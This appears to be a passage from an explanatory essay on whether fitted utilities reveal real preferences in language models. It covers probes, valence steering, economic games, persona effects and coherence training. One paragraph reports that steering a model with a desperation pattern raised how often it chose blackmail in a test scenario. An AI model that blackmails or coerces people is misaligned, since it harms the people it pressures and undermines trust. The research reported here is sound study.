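The advice results are the strongest, but "Which should I donate to?" is close to "Which do you prefer?", and a model could answer both by judging which organization does more good. Still, a model's recommendations don't have to match its preferences. When Jee and Shaw asked about films, models' rankings by recommendation and by preference correlated at only about 0.3.

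Refusals are better evidence of transfer, because declining to answer isn't another way of making the same comparison. But refusals and preferences could still share a cause. A model may rank controversial recipients low and also avoid discussing them, without the ranking causing the refusals. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation.

On the reading questions, even the statistically significant effects were tiny. The model with the strongest correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least-preferred recipients and 89.5% for its favorites, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. With only ten recipients per model, the multi-step tasks could have missed an effect of that size.

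These results fit those of Zhou and Ackerman. Preferences predicted what models recommended but had little or no effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on the quality of the models' work, or the preferences may be associations learned from text that are strong enough to produce a ranking but too weak to guide action. The explanations have different consequences for safety because, if the first is right, this effect might appear in a model with less helpfulness training.

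### When the model is free to choose

If training a model to be helpful hides its preferences, they should be easier to see when it isn't working for anyone. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, first asked several of Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms. The rooms held letters about the model's favorite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model toured all four rooms to learn what they contained, and could then explore freely. In some sessions, the researchers added costs and rewards.

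The preferences the models had stated generally correlated with where they went, although more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. This extends the evidence from answers to actions, since a model that enters a room then reads the letters there. But the model still chooses from a short list of described options, and it may treat its stated interests as part of a role it should keep up.

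Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, instead of offering fixed pairs. They matched each answer to the utilities fitted earlier and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest utility. This is evidence against the idea that the ranking exists only when a prompt lists two options. However, the test covers only what models say they would choose, so it doesn't show how they would act in a real situation.

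### Looking inside the model

If a utility function causes a model's choices, the model's internal activity should contain some trace of it. Researchers can look for this trace with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activity while it processed that outcome alone. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted choices barely better than chance. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, they predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did.

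The probe's success is better evidence for a single score per outcome than the choices alone, because the probe isn't given the alternative. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. It might detect how pleasant a description sounds, which would predict many of the choices even if the model's choices didn't depend on it.

To show that a pattern of activity causes choices, researchers have to change it. Berg and Kaiser changed a model's pattern for *valence*, the quality of being good or bad. To get this pattern, they averaged the model's activity over short passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted its average over passages about states such as distress and dread. The model first wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Berg and Kaiser then ran the same text through the model again, adding the valence pattern only during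 the passages about one zone. They removed the pattern before asking which zone the model would like to continue in.

The text was therefore the same in every condition, yet the model favored that zone more when the pattern had been more positive. Five of seven open-weight models showed a robust effect, and random patterns had much smaller effects. In OLMo 2 32B, the link between hidden valence and choice was nearly absent before instruction training. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

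This shows that an internal pattern related to good and bad can drive a choice, but not that the same pattern produces the utilities fitted to the questionnaire's 500 outcomes. Researchers could test that by measuring the pattern's strength for each outcome, then strengthening it for some of them and refitting the utilities.

The effect was also about as large when the text described another person's visit to the zones. The model seems to store information about the zone, such as "this zone is good", rather than a memory of how its own visit felt.

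Utilities may not be the only internal cause of a model's behavior. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people would sooner leave the room than brush a cockroach off their desk, even knowing it is harmless. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in a language model in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. When researchers added a pattern associated with desperation, the model chose blackmail in a test scenario 72% of the time, up from 22%. In their view, neither the model's goals nor its grasp of the situation had changed. If so, a utility function fitted to answers the model gave in a calm state would predict its behavior poorly in a desperate one.

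### Choice tasks and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences estimated from choice tasks predict how models play games. Three models, including Gemma 4 31B, completed 15 tasks of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment, and played three games with a partner. The researchers fitted the same kind of utility function to both sets of choices.

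Part of this function describes how a player values its own payoff X and its partner's payoff Y:

(1 − a)X + aY,

where a measures altruism. In one of the games, the *public goods game*, each player can keep tokens or contribute them. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.

Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. If a is 0.5, keeping the token is worth 0.5 and contributing it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the player contributes. If a is 0, keeping it is worth 1 and contributing it is worth 0.6, so the player keeps it.

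All three models had an *a* of about 0.5 in the choice tasks and close to 0 in every game. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. When Abels and colleagues used the utilities from the choice tasks to predict the last round of each game, they underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves.

Shortsightedness can't easily explain the difference, because the method allows for limited planning and random errors, and there is nothing left to plan for in the last round. But the game prompts disclosed the rule the partner would follow, which may have made the partner look more like a program than a person, and a model that shares with people might not share with a program.

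Models fitted to one game did help to predict choices in the others, so the games seem to share something that the choice tasks miss. But the weight on the environment was close to zero when players shared a limited resource, and higher when they had to prevent a collective loss. The better predictions across games could also come partly from habits of play, which the researchers carried over together with the preferences.

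### What are the numbers about?

Scores fitted to a model's comparisons of city populations measure how large the model judges each city to be, not what it wants. Similarly, the models that Slama and colleagues studied could alphabetize donation recipients almost perfectly. That order was as coherent as any preference could be, but it was unrelated to which recipients the models preferred.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the difference between a preference and a factual judgement in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but when a list doesn't match the basket, the man should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should correct his list. A preference is like the shopping list, because it guides what someone does. The fitted utilities could be like either list, and we can't tell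 which from how well they fit the model's answers.

The fitted utilities may describe what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

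We would expect this from a model that had only learned the majority view. If 70% of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The model might also share the majority's preferences, but a model with no preferences could produce the same result.

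A second possibility is that the utilities belong to a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted utilities to its choices between US policies. These utilities had a clear structure and differed mainly along a left-right axis. The model can represent all of these political views, but it can't hold them all itself. The values it reports when it isn't told whom to answer as might also belong to a character, the helpful assistant.

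Transfer to new tasks doesn't rule this out, because an assigned character's preferences can transfer too. Abels and colleagues also instructed models to adopt particular priorities. Models told to be completely selfish had an average estimated altruism of 0.05 in the games, and those told to be completely selfless had 0.93. The match was looser for models told to care only about the environment, whose weight on it should have been 1 but was estimated at 0.98, 0.88 and 0.42 in the three games.

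A researcher can use the assistant's utilities to predict what a chatbot will recommend, as long as the chatbot stays in that role. But claiming that the underlying network has goals of its own requires evidence that the utilities persist when the network plays a different character. At least the political utilities changed depending on which politician Llama 3.3 70B was simulating.

### Training a model to obey the axioms

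The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes in *Revealed Rationality* that developers use representation theorems to make models more coherent. A developer would measure how far a model's answers violate a theorem's axioms and use that measure as a penalty in training, without having to label any answer as right or wrong.

One of his examples uses a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 about choices on a budget. Suppose a model acts as a shopper with $10 to spend on each of two days:

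| | Apple | Loaf of bread | Choice | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 loaves ($10) | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 loaves ($10) | $8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and kept $2, so Monday's choice reveals a preference for Monday's basket. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the amount of food can account for both choices.

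The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out such conflicts. If a chain of choices reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then A must not have been cheaper than B when the shopper bought B. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function makes each choice the best one the shopper could afford. If such a function exists, then one with diminishing returns also exists.

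We can measure a violation by shrinking the budgets until the conflict disappears. If we multiply both budgets by a number below 0.8, then on each day the shopper can no longer afford the other day's basket, so neither choice reveals a preference. The penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average penalty on such tasks was below 0.003, lower than people's in comparable experiments. But those tasks had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes it easier to be consistent.

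As Andrews emphasizes, the penalty doesn't affect which objective a model ends up with. A model that always spent its whole budget on the most harmful item available could satisfy the axiom perfectly.

Training models to answer coherently could also make coherence weaker evidence of a value system. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as evidence partly because it increased with capability even though nobody had trained the models on these comparisons. Suppose a model with stable values passes a coherence test 90% of the time, and a model without them passes 30% of the time. Passing then triples the odds that a model has stable values. If training makes both kinds of model pass 99% of the time, passing leaves the odds unchanged. Such training may already weaken the evidence from newer models, because Jhaveri and colleagues list several methods for training models to behave the same way when prompts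 differ only in an irrelevant detail.

A preference produced by training can still be real. People learn many of their preferences, and the link between hidden valence and choice in OLMo 2 also came from training. The question is whether the trained coherence extends to situations outside the training. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. A model could pass this test by shopping consistently as a parent and investing consistently as a retiree, even if the two roles had unrelated utilities.

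Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference questions to change its values rather than to make it more coherent. They trained it to choose as a simulated assembly of US citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open-ended questions matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers conclude that the model mostly kept using its utilities. A harder test would be to train a model on one kind of choice, such as shopping, and then check whether the same utilities predict which rooms it enters or how many tokens it contributes.
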